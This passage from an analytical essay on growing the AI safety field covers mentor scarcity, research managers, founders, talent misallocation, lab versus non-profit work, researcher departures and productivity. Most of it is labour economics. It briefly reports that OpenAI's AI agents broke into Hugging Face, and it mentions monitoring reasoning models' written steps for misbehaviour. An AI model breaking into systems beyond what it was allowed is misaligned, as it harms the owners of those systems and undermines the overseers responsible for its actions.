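where s is the number of juniors per senior, c the share of trained juniors who become mentors, T the years of training and d the share of seniors who leave each year. The table shows what happens if one thing changes and the rest stay the same:

| Change | Yearly growth in seniors |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Twice as many applicants | 7% |
| Half as many seniors leave | 12% |
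| Each senior supervises three juniors | 15% |
| Training takes two years | 15% |
| 20 seniors join from other fields | 17% (first year) |
| Half of trained juniors become mentors | 23% |

The formula does not include the number of applicants. If the seniors still supervise 400 juniors and employers get no better at choosing among applicants, a thousand more applications will only increase the number of rejections by the same amount.

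The formula slightly overestimates growth because it assumes that a third of juniors finish each year. In a growing field, fewer than a third do, because more than a third are still in their first year. If every junior takes exactly three years, growth is about 6 per cent with no change, 10 per cent with half as many departures, and 18 per cent if half of trained juniors become mentors. The options still rank in the same order.

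McAleese's estimates imply that technical AI safety grew by 21 to 26 per cent a year, compared with 7 per cent for the imaginary field. For the imaginary field to reach 21 per cent, each senior would have to supervise between three and four juniors, or about 29 seniors would have to join from elsewhere in the first year. Either the invented numbers are too pessimistic for AI safety, or the field has found ways around the limit.

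A field short of mentors can still grow if each senior researcher takes on more juniors, as happened in biomedical laboratories during the doubling of the NIH budget, even if each junior then gets less supervision. The shortage may therefore lead to worse training, which a count of researchers wouldn't show.

### Whether mentors are really scarce

Kidd told Haimes that mentorship was still the main bottleneck in AI safety. But he said that 275 people had applied to be mentors for MATS's summer programme, and that MATS had rejected about 80 per cent of them. (That would leave about 55 mentors, but MATS lists 100 for summer 2026, perhaps because several mentors can share an application.) He thought at least 100 of those rejected, and maybe 150, were good enough, and he passed their names to other programmes.

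If each had taken one fellow, these rejected mentors could have supervised all 63 applicants on that summer's waiting list. Kidd says money doesn't limit MATS either. The limit may therefore be MATS's ability to run a larger programme, or a preference for only the best mentors.

This doesn't contradict what employers say, because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. A MATS mentor advises someone for twelve weeks while MATS handles the practical side, and if the fellow turns out badly, the mentor loses some time. A team leader at METR is responsible for a colleague's work for years. The field can easily have more willing mentors than it needs and still be short of people able to manage.

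If so, using the spare mentors to expand fellowships would help more people through their first few months of research but then leave them competing for the same number of junior posts. In the stock model, a fellowship provides twelve weeks of the three years of training, and the employer has to provide most of the rest.

### Research managers

Some of a supervisor's work, such as judging whether a question is worth a year of someone's time, requires an excellent scientist, but much of it does not. MATS employs research managers who plan projects with fellows, keep them on schedule, help them talk to their mentors and listen when things go badly. According to 80,000 Hours, research managers are hard to find partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. The managers need management experience and some familiarity with the field, but often don't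 need to be great researchers.

*Advice for budding research managers* treats wanting to help other people as the most important qualification for a research manager, ahead of wanting to do research. But the managers at MATS say friendliness is not enough without a technical background, and many have advanced degrees in subjects such as computer science or physics. Employers therefore recruit research managers from much the same pool as researchers, though they can also hire people whom research didn't suit. Daniel Filan, for example, finished a doctorate in AI, decided against a research career and became a research manager at MATS because he liked talking to researchers about their work.

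Filan estimated how much a research manager adds to research output. Fellows estimate, on average, that research management helps them get 18 per cent more done, so a manager with six fellows would add 6 × 0.18 = 1.08 times the output of an average fellow. Filan calls it plausible but not obvious that the fellows' estimates are right, since they have to guess how they would have done without help. One former fellow wrote that their productivity had more than doubled.

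Even if the 1.08 figure is correct, someone who could have done as much research as an average fellow adds only 8 per cent of one person's work by managing instead, so the figure does not justify turning researchers into managers. The gain is larger if she is a better manager than researcher, and much larger if she allows the organisation to hire people it would otherwise have turned away. One of the 2024 interviewers suggested that such a manager makes room for five to ten iterators and deserves credit for about half of what they produce, or 2.5 to 5 people's work. This is also a guess, but it shows that the gain depends heavily on whether managers create new posts. The 18 per cent figure does not include that effect, because it measures only how much managers help people who already have posts.

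Organisations can also make the job easier to fill by dividing it. Google DeepMind separates people managers from research leads, so no one has to be good at both. The interviewer expected Anthropic to do something similar if a lack of managers seriously held it back.

*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, written by someone who had managed six research groups on a programme called MARS, argues that researchers without a full-time job should consider spending about three months as a research manager on a fellowship. The field has plenty of these researchers, but many would leave for a research post as soon as they got one, so this would help fellowships more than employers who need a manager to stay for years.

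### Recent fellows and experienced outsiders

Beginners can also learn from people only slightly ahead of them. Many MATS fellows have mentored on AI Safety Camp or SPAR, a remote research programme, during their own fellowship or soon afterwards. Kidd considers this one of the main benefits of choosing the strongest applicants.

Using recent fellows as mentors challenges the premise that few people can supervise. There may be few people who can set an agenda for a team, but many more can help a beginner get a first experiment working. In the stock model, using recent fellows is like shortening the time before a junior starts to supervise. There seem to be no published data on whether the people they mentor do as well as those with senior mentors, so it is unclear how much quality the field would lose.

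Kidd also gives some reason to doubt that newcomers need close supervision. He told Haimes that people develop research taste mainly by forming and testing many hypotheses, whether their supervisor is good or bad. Some doctoral students manage with supervisors who are hardly ever there. Others presumably don't, and they are harder to notice because they leave research.

Experienced managers from other fields are the most obvious untapped source of management talent. yams and colleagues thought that amplifiers were in good supply outside AI safety, and that organisations often hired them successfully even when they knew little about the field. Iterators from outside could need six months or more of extra training, and connectors were almost impossible to hire from outside. But too few managers were arriving from other fields, and too few technical staff were moving into management, to meet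 demand.

The difficulty seems to be in bringing experienced people into the field. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* says there are fewer established routes into management and operations than into research. In *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, 13 experienced professionals described entering AI safety as the most complicated career move they had made.

If the 2024 report is right that good managers are plentiful elsewhere, this part of the shortage comes from how organisations recruit, and training more junior researchers won't fix it. In the imaginary field, hiring 20 experienced people in a year would increase growth from 7 to 17 per cent. But they would need to be able to supervise research as soon as they arrived, and employers disagree about whether outsiders can.

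### Starting new organisations

Existing employers may grow too slowly to use the people available. Marius Hobbhahn argued this in 2023, soon after he helped found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. His hiring round had attracted far more good applicants than Apollo could employ. He guessed that the field had two people who could contribute within a month for every post, and up to 20 per post if it counted those who could contribute within six months with decent mentoring. He acknowledged that he had no solid method for these estimates and that a founder was bound to see a need for more organisations.

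In his view, the field would lose little if more than half of the new organisations failed, because most of their staff would not otherwise have had a job in safety and could take their experience elsewhere. He thought a new group did not need a brilliant agenda, since it could begin by repeating and extending other people's work. He suggested that funders offer five people $250,000 to $500,000 to try working together for six months.

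Hobbhahn agreed mentorship was a serious bottleneck but thought new organisations would relieve it. Every mentor was once a junior, and many fairly junior people already had good research judgement or had managed people elsewhere. Other capable mentors worked at large laboratories that were growing too slowly to give them anyone to supervise. The headcount limits MATS heard about in 2025 fit this description, though MATS doesn't say how many organisations had them.

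Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, had only one person working mainly on technical safety grants in 2023. In its experience, new organisations with young, inexperienced founders often ran into complications, so it set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding that person's training.

Two years later, Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives researchers too much status and founders too little, so people who could build organisations become researchers instead. The number of applicants to mentor at MATS was growing by 50 per cent a year, and the number of fellowship applicants faster still, while the number of people working in safety research grew by only 25 per cent. He wanted the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years. At 25 per cent a year it would grow sixfold in that time, while a tenfold increase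 needs 33 per cent a year and a hundredfold increase 78 per cent.

Kidd founds organisations himself, and he described his post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, as containing many "hot takes" with less support than he would have liked. Readers objected that growth is not the same as progress. A company that makes a bad product eventually loses its customers, but a safety non-profit can go on for years if its funders are happy. Founders therefore have to judge for themselves whether their research matters, often without a mentor. One reader struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one very experienced co-founder, and someone else asked whether Apollo had one.

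Another reader had recruited for AI safety at workshops between 2018 and 2020, hoping to have more impact through the recruits than by working alone. The clearest result was that one participant became interested in AI, quit an unrelated job and went to OpenAI to make its models more capable.

Another objection is that founders and operations leads may be as scarce as mentors. Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. She guesses that at most a few dozen people or groups start AI safety organisations each year, and she knows of no incubator (a programme that helps founders get started) that has reported a lack of promising candidates. The evidence of a shortage is stronger for operations, where employers struggle to fill senior posts. An organisation without a head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers. A shortage of leaders could also be hard to see, because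 a researcher may take over a leaderless organisation out of duty.

The 2024 interviews suggest comparing small and large organisations by the kinds of people they need. Ten organisations of eight people need ten founders with ideas worth pursuing, but those founders can do most of the managing. One organisation of 80 can work on a single founder's ideas, but it needs a layer of managers and someone to run operations. Starting small organisations therefore takes fewer amplifiers but more experienced connectors, who are probably rarer. Inexperienced connectors are plentiful, and yams and colleagues noted that MATS attracted more aspiring connectors than people in the field knew how to use.

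How many training places a new organisation adds also depends on what its founder was doing before. A researcher who leaves a team where she supervised two juniors takes away two places, and her organisation has to replace them before the field gains any. A founder who supervised nobody, because her laboratory gave her no posts to fill, adds places from her first hire.

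## Where existing researchers work and why they leave

Whether a job change helps the field, such as when someone leaves to found an organisation, depends partly on the job the person gave up. A field's people are misallocated if moving them among existing roles would raise its total output. This can happen even without vacancies or rejected applicants, because some people may be in the wrong roles.

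Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 equally able researchers work on two equally important problems. The output on each problem is the square root of the number of people working on it, so each extra person adds less than the one before. With 90 people on the first problem and 10 on the second, total output is 9.49 + 3.16 = 12.65. Moving ten people from the first problem to the second would raise total output by 6 per cent. Hiring ten new people instead would raise it by 4 per cent if they worked on the first problem and by 10 per cent if they worked on the second. Moving people helps this much only if they are about as good at the second problem as at the first, and specialists often aren't.

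### How people end up in the wrong job

Economists usually start from a model that A. D. Roy published in 1951. In his example people can hunt or fish, and he asked whether the best hunters would hunt and the best fishermen would fish. The model assumes that each person chooses the job where their own reward is highest. Suppose someone would produce x₁ in one job and x₂ in another, and employers pay w₁ and w₂ for each unit. She takes the first job if

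w₁x₁ > w₂x₂.

If each unit is worth v₁ and v₂ to society, she does more good in the first job only if

v₁x₁ > v₂x₂.

The two conditions agree when pay is proportional to social value. When it isn't, some people choose the job where they do less good.

In an invented example, an engineer could earn $600,000 a year improving a frontier laboratory's products or $250,000 testing models at a non-profit. Her work would be worth $700,000 a year to society at the laboratory and $1 million at the non-profit. If she cares only about pay, she takes the laboratory job and society loses $300,000 a year. She chooses the non-profit only if working on safety is worth at least $350,000 a year to her. The non-profit therefore attracts people who care a lot about safety and people who couldn't earn much more elsewhere, and neither group is necessarily the best at testing models.

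Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, applied this reasoning to the most able people in a country. These people gain most from jobs in which slightly more ability brings much more income. Such jobs tend to have a large market, let people apply their ability across a large operation, and let them keep much of the value they create. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, while an inventor can put her idea into a product and sell it to everyone.

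If rent-seeking (taking wealth from others instead of creating it) offers the best rewards, the most talented people go into it, and the rest of the economy loses the people who would have improved its methods. Murphy and colleagues found that countries with a higher share of engineering students grew faster and those with a higher share of law students grew more slowly. This is only a correlation, and fast growth could attract students to engineering.

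The argument applies to AI safety even if frontier laboratories aren't rent-seekers. A researcher who makes a model cheaper to run improves a product with a huge market, and her shares give her part of the gain. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw may benefit everyone, but most people will never pay her for it. Murphy and colleagues also thought that equal pay and teamwork without individual credit put off the most able people, so a non-profit with a flat pay scale may have particular trouble keeping its best researchers.

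### What misallocation cost the United States

Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) estimated losses of this kind in *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, which studied the barriers that kept women and black men out of skilled jobs. White men made up 94 per cent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 per cent in 2010. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job she could get was as a legal secretary.

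The researchers added three forces to Roy's model. Discrimination at work acts like a tax on a group's earnings, barriers to education make skills more expensive to acquire, and preferences or social norms make some jobs less attractive to a group. If r_i is the average reward that members of a group get from occupation i after all this, the share who choose it is

p_i = r_i^θ / Σ r_s^θ,

where the sum covers all occupations, including work at home. A higher θ means that people's abilities vary less from one occupation to another, so they respond more to rewards. In the main version θ is 2.

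In 1980 young white women were a quarter as likely as young white men to be lawyers. If the two groups had faced the same rewards in all other occupations, women's reward from law must have been about half of men's, because 0.5² = 0.25. But this calculation doesn't show whether women faced barriers or disliked law.

Hsieh and colleagues used pay to separate these explanations. If women had disliked law, the few who entered would have needed unusually high pay to make up for it. But the gap between men's and women's pay was almost the same among lawyers as among secretaries, although women were 64 times as likely as men to be secretaries. They therefore attributed most of the difference to barriers, assuming that any differences in innate talent between the groups stayed constant over time.

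In the main version, falling barriers explain 41.5 per cent of the growth in output per person between 1960 and 2010, and the main versions range from 20 to 40 per cent. Removing the remaining barriers would raise output by 9.9 per cent. The estimate depends on people being better at some jobs than others. If everyone is equally able at every job and chooses by taste alone, falling barriers explain only 5.6 per cent of growth, and falling barriers and changes in group preferences together explain about 20 per cent.

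Even this estimate of misallocation includes a large extra supply of workers, because falling barriers brought many women into paid work who would otherwise have worked at home. Falling barriers explain only 24 per cent of the growth in output per worker. Lower barriers to acquiring skills alone explain 36 per cent of the growth in output per person, compared with 8 per cent for reduced discrimination at work.

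If technical AI safety lost the same 9.9 per cent to misallocation, fixing the problem would be equivalent to adding about 60 researchers to the 600 McAleese counted. This is only a comparison of scale, because the American figure covers just barriers of race and sex. The figure also leaves out the gap between private and social returns that Murphy and colleagues discussed, which may be larger in AI safety than in most occupations.

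AI safety has barriers of its own. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that people who work on American policy usually have to live in or near Washington, and those who work on European policy usually have to live in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. An excellent researcher without the required citizenship may end up working for whichever employer can sponsor a visa, even if she would be much more useful to a government.

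### Laboratories, non-profits, universities and governments

According to McAleese's lists, about a tenth of the field works at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The share rises to a little over a quarter using Glass.ai's higher count of safety staff at the labs. Most of the others work for non-profits, universities and governments.

Nobody has measured what one more person would add at each employer, so it is unclear whether the laboratories have too many of the field's researchers or too few. Pay at least suggests where people will tend to go. Non-profit work can pay well, as METR's posts at up to $503,000 a year show. But 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that AI companies can pay staff millions of dollars to speed up progress, and that the safety field can't match this. There seems to be no published survey of safety researchers' pay by type of employer for 2025 or 2026.

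Part of that pay is in shares. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* reported that Anthropic was going public that day. Shares in a public company are easier to sell, so some employees may be able to afford a large pay cut to join a non-profit or a government. But employees who are still waiting to receive shares have a reason to stay. It is too early to know whether the listing will do more to move people out of Anthropic's safety teams or to keep them there longer.

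### Researchers and everyone else

The safety field trains far more researchers than other staff. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 researchers and 300 non-researchers in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Non-researchers would then be 13 per cent of fellows, whereas non-technical staff were about 45 per cent of McAleese's count. The gap is wide, though the categories don't match exactly, since AI policy researchers are researchers but not technical staff.

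Critics of this imbalance argue that it also puts people in the wrong jobs. A research fellowship is one of the easiest ways for a newcomer to show commitment to AI safety, so people who want to manage organisations or work with politicians apply for one too. Someone who is better than 94 per cent of applicants at research may still be rejected, even if she would be better than 99 per cent of them at government work. Those admitted were chosen for their research ability, and some later take management or policy jobs that use their second-best skill.

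The main reply is that many of these jobs need technical judgement. An employer can teach a researcher to manage people, but can't easily teach an experienced manager enough mathematics and machine learning to choose between research projects. This is a good reason to recruit research managers from among researchers, but a weaker one for recruiting researchers to run events, handle accounts or persuade legislators.

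IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. This fits the Roy model, because the typical technical job pays more than the typical fieldbuilding job. Zurek thinks the field also gives leaders too little in return for their responsibility, much as Kidd argued about founders. Student organisers of university groups have fieldbuilding experience, but most want to become researchers.

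80,000 Hours reports that leaders across the field broadly agreed that many people in research and policy jobs should move to fieldbuilding. It cites BlueDot as evidence of how much fieldbuilders can achieve. BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time safety jobs. If BlueDot made each of those now in safety jobs 10 per cent more likely to enter the field, its seven staff would deserve credit for about 100 careers, or 14 each.

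The 10 per cent is a guess, and 80,000 Hours is itself a fieldbuilding organisation. The nearly 1,000 people are almost as many as McAleese counts in the whole field, so BlueDot's definition of a safety job must be broad or his count much too low. A more basic problem is displacement, where a new hire takes a post that someone else would have filled. If other good candidates would have done the 100 extra people's jobs almost as well, BlueDot added far less than 100 careers' worth of work.

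Displacement is less of a worry for grantmaking, because there are too few grantmakers to assess every promising project. Hazell puts their number at 30 to 60, which is about 3 to 5 per cent of the field on McAleese's count. If 20 of McAleese's 600 technical researchers became grantmakers, the number of technical researchers would fall by about 3 per cent, but the number of grantmakers would rise by a third to two-thirds. This looks like the clearest case of misallocation in the field, provided the 20 people would be good at grantmaking.

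Finding such people is hard. A grantmaker who spoke to Zurek said that senior safety researchers usually had to give up very valuable work to join a foundation. Experienced outside hires didn't always do well in the job, so foundations often preferred to hire someone young who shared the mission and give them time to learn. Hazell got his job at Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school. But 80,000 Hours has described grantmaking as a job for people who already know a field well, and others have complained that grantmakers in AI governance have rarely done advocacy themselves.

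The grantmaker answered that complaint by saying that experience in advocacy teaches less than one might think. Policy results are slow and hard to trace to any one cause, so advocates themselves disagree about which of their actions helped. This is reasonable, but the grantmaker had started in grantmaking early and so had a career to defend.

### Crowded and neglected problems

Data on how researchers divide their time among problems are even scarcer. MATS offers tracks in empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and computing infrastructure, and three-quarters of its summer 2026 applicants chose the empirical track. If the leaders who ranked technical research tenth at the February summit are right, the next generation is heading for an area that is already relatively well supplied. But those leaders were giving opinions about priorities, and each person can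 still accomplish more in a well-staffed area than in a neglected one.

Information security is one neglected area. In an analysis that Zurek cites, nearly half the posts at AI laboratories on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for security skills, but very few programmes train people in AI security. Better security could stop criminals or governments from stealing a powerful model. Zurek is unsure how long the shortage will last, because AI systems are getting better at security work.

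A company can respond to this kind of shortage faster than a field can. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had counted there in the spring. The company did not have to advertise posts or interview outside applicants, and the engineers could move without leaving a well-paying employer.

But hardly any of this work was safety research. None of the three areas is alignment, interpretability or control, and only security is close to the dangers that most safety researchers worry about. Making a service more reliable mainly helps customers. The move therefore added few safety researchers, if any, though it shows how quickly a laboratory could enlarge its safety teams if it wanted to. Nobody has the power to reassign people in this way across the more than 100 separate organisations on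 McAleese's lists.

Work on some safety problems depends on very few people. Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour, but new designs could make this impossible. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who co-led an influential paper on the subject, worked at OpenAI until the company fired them in autumn 2026.

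### Inside or outside the laboratories

The main argument for working at a frontier laboratory is access. Employees can study models before release, run experiments that outsiders can't afford, and argue with the people who decide what to build. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, in July. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the writer Zvi quotes a commentator who thought that Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang were central to all of OpenAI's biggest recent safety developments. These included that investigation and an attempt to get laboratories to agree on a standard for keeping models monitorable.

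The counterargument is that the employer decides how much an employee can do with this access. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security staff called in three researchers in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with this person. A week later, the company fired all three.

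OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Korbak said a manager told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was, he said, his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. Outsiders can't tell who is right from these statements, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they never received written reasons.

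Either account is a problem for the argument from access. If the researchers are right, employees can lose their jobs for cooperating too closely with an outside evaluator. If OpenAI is right, employees are still not allowed to share some important facts about its models with independent experts. Wang warned that her former colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks more people should put pressure on AI companies. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that journalists, advocates and employees who object or resign have achieved a lot with modest effort. He says this is because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are afraid that staff who come to see them as the villains will leave and put off new recruits.

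This second reason also supports having worried people inside the companies, because only employees can put pressure on a company by resigning. The people with the most leverage may not be safety researchers. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development, and she guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier laboratories. There were nearly four times as many signatories as safety staff found by Glass.ai at the four companies, so most of the signatories probably do other work.

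A capabilities researcher who stays to keep this leverage also continues to make AI more capable. Moving to their own company's safety team might be better for some of these researchers. They already know the models, are worried enough to sign a petition, and wouldn't have to change employers, but the company would have to create the posts.

The choice between working inside and outside a laboratory also depends on who would do the job otherwise. Suppose a researcher's work is worth 100 units a year at a laboratory and 60 at a non-profit, where she has less access to models. If she turns the laboratory down, it hires someone whose work is worth 90, so she adds 10 by taking the job. If the non-profit's next candidate would be worth 30, she adds 30 there. With these invented numbers, she does more good at the non-profit, even though her own work is worth less there.

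A researcher can add more at a laboratory than at a non-profit if the laboratory has no good second choice. Anthropic's interpretability team struggled to find a manager, so a suitable candidate might have added far more there than at a non-profit with several good applicants. Employers could tell candidates how hard a particular post is to fill, which is more useful than general advice to work inside or outside laboratories.

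Laboratories have recently started to let in outside researchers. Anthropic announced that it would give METR staff access to its offices, tools and systems much like an employee's, though Anthropic's staff still can't tell them about model architectures (Hindustan Times). OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. These evaluators can see inside a laboratory without depending on it for their salary. But METR is small, so sending people to a laboratory leaves fewer for its other work.

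### Who left and why

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems smarter than people, lost both of its leaders in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever resigned without mentioning safety. Jan Leike followed two days later and said that safety had come second to attractive products. In April, the company had fired team member Leopold Aschenbrenner and former member Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*).

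Other OpenAI staff left that year for reasons similar to Leike's. Daniel Kokotajlo had lost confidence that the company's leaders would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, found it hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world. The Uruguayan newspaper El Observador reported these reasons in its list of resignations, *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*.

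Departures with public warnings or disputes continued in 2026:

| Who left | Job | When | Reason or main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most |
| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | February | Plans for advertising in ChatGPT |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Head of hardware and robotics, OpenAI | March | The company's agreement with the Pentagon |
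| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | September | A race towards superintelligence |
| David Robinson | Transparency lead on the safety team, OpenAI | By early October | Wants laboratories run like nuclear plants |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Safety researchers, OpenAI | About the start of October | Fired; the reason is in dispute |

Hitzig's reasons come from Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, and Robinson's from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

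Coxon, whose resignation got the most attention, was not a safety researcher. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. If his warning was right, his departure reduced the number of people making AI more dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important remaining Anthropic staff publicly agreed with him. A week later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, described a surge of public attention to AI risk, though chief executives' calls for a slowdown had added to it.

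The table is not enough to calculate a rate of departure. Only five of the eight people in it clearly held safety jobs, about 1 per cent of the 373 safety staff Glass.ai counted. The true rate must be higher, because newspapers don't report when someone quietly leaves for better pay, a doctorate or a less stressful life. Departures from non-profits get even less coverage. One of the few reports is a 2023 post, cited by Zurek, in which a fund manager mentioned fast turnover among the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker.

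Journalists are also more likely to cover people who left on principle, so news coverage probably exaggerates how often that happens. But higher pay would not have done much to retain those people. A laboratory that wants to retain them has to keep their trust, because part of a safety researcher's reward is the belief that the work does good. Someone who loses that belief, as Ngo did, is worse off on the same salary, and other jobs become more attractive.

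### Leaving an employer and leaving the field

Some people who left OpenAI in 2024 stayed in AI safety. Leike continued to work on alignment at Anthropic. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, which most people would count as leaving. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligent AI safely. Whether he left the field depends on whether that counts as safety work.

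Suppose that 15 of every 100 researchers leave their employers each year and ten of these take another safety job. Employers lose 15 per cent of their staff, but the field retains 95 per cent of its researchers. If the ten move to jobs where they are more useful, the field may benefit from their moves. Measuring retention in the field therefore requires tracking researchers after they leave an employer.

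Alumni surveys come closest to tracking whether people stay in AI safety. MATS reported that 78 per cent of alumni in its 2024 survey were working on AI safety, and has since put the figure at about 80 per cent for people who took part before 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that Chris Clay also arrived at around 80 per cent in his summary of several programmes, though he gave reasons to doubt that figure.

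People who have left the field have less reason to answer such a survey. MATS got 123 responses to its survey in the third quarter of 2025, from a programme that had trained 446 people by early 2026. In its analysis, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. Suppose 30 per cent of alumni responded and 95 per cent of those worked in safety. If 74 per cent of the non-respondents also worked in safety, the overall figure would be 80 per cent. If only half of them did, it would be 64 per cent.

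The results of that survey are also hard to interpret. The table implies that 101 of 106 alumni, or 95 per cent, were at AI safety organisations, but the written summary gives 50 to 80 per cent or more. About 81 per cent were supposedly at frontier laboratories. The 95 and 81 per cent figures can both be right only if the analysis counts the laboratories as safety organisations or some people gave more than one employer. The analysis might therefore count someone building products at a laboratory as having gone into AI safety.

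The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. More research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. Unlike added skill, the last three don't make someone a better researcher. They mainly help employers find and trust people who may already have been good enough, so part of what looks like extra supply from MATS may be better matching.

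If 80 per cent of alumni now work in the field, the yearly rate of departure depends on how many ever entered it. Suppose the average alumnus finished two years ago. If everyone entered, about 11 per cent left each year, and the field has a problem keeping people. If only 85 per cent entered, only 3 per cent left each year, and most of the loss happened before the first job.

MATS could find out which is closer by recording every graduate's employer and type of work once a year, using public profiles for people who don't reply. It would help to record seniority too, because departures matter more among senior staff. When they leave, there are fewer places for juniors.

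## Getting more from current staff

Besides keeping its researchers, a field can help them get more done. Research productivity is useful output per researcher per year. If 600 researchers became a fifth more productive, the field would gain as much output as from hiring 120 more at current productivity, without employers having to find, assess or train anyone.

The hard part of getting more from current staff is deciding what counts as useful work. Economists who study science mostly count papers and citations, which makes sense if research is meant to add to knowledge, but AI safety research aims to reduce a risk. An evaluator who persuades a laboratory to delay a dangerous model may publish nothing that year, and a paper on cheaper training can collect thousands of citations while increasing the danger.

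Papers are not even a full record of activity. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covered every alignment preprint, every post on the Alignment Forum (a site where researchers publish informally) and a year of Twitter posts, but it would still have missed any work the laboratories kept private. Expert ratings could replace counting papers, but the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the topics. Most evidence on research productivity therefore comes from other sciences or from software.

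### What a productivity gain is worth in hires

A simple formula for a field's output is

Y = A·L^k,

where L is the number of researchers and A is how productive they are with the tools and support they have. The exponent k describes how output grows with numbers. If k is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If k is below 1, they partly duplicate one another, as when two teams spend the spring on the same interpretability experiment without knowing it. Chad Jones, whose calculation of optimal research spending Romer cited, used an exponent of this kind in a 1995 model of economic growth.

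To match a 20 per cent rise in A by hiring, a field of 600 would have to grow to 600 × 1.2^(1/k). The values of k in this table are assumptions:

| k | Hires equal to a 20% rise in productivity | Extra output if the field doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100% |
| 0.7 | about 180 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 264 | 41% |

At k = 0.7, a newcomer adds only 70 per cent of what the average researcher produces, even if she is equally able. The value of k for AI safety is unknown. The field has more than 100 organisations and nobody divides the work among them, which suggests considerable duplication. Some duplication is useful, though, because a second team may find an error in the first team's result.

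A can also fall as a field uses up its easier discoveries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If k is 1, A has fallen by a factor of 18. If k is 0.7, 18 times as many people do only 7.6 times as much research, so A has fallen by a factor of 7.6 and duplication explains the rest. A need not fall in the same way for safety researchers, because they get new models to study every few months, whereas chip designers have pursued the same goal for fifty years.

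### A few people produce much of the output

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but their output is very unequal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of scientists who publish n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 scientists with one paper, there would be 25 with two and one with ten.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, looked for the same pattern in recent data. They counted the articles that 490,185 researchers in 54 fields published in their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. In every field, a power law, which allows for many more extreme values, fitted the counts better than a bell curve. They found much the same among entertainers, politicians and athletes, who brought the total to 633,263 people.

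This is good evidence against the bell curve but weaker evidence for a power law, because O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only these two shapes. They also excluded researchers with no articles in those journals. Those they included averaged fewer than two articles each, so most were bunched at the bottom of the scale and a bell curve was bound to fit badly.

Some of the inequality in article counts also comes from differences in staff and years of work rather than ability. A student who published once and left research has one article to his name, while the head of a large laboratory may get full credit for everything her staff write.

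If performance in AI safety is anything like this unequal, selection mistakes lose more output than they would under the earlier bell-curve model. The estimate that a programme with a validity of 0.5 rejects 94 of its best 126 applicants still holds, since it depends only on how applicants rank. But one of those 94 might have produced as much as ten ordinary fellows. A mentor's rating out of ten can't record a difference that large when the average fellow already gets more than 7.

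### What collaborators lose when a star dies

A very productive researcher may also make other people more productive. This is hard to measure because good scientists tend to choose good collaborators. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) avoids this problem by studying what happened to eminent life scientists' collaborators after the scientists died unexpectedly.

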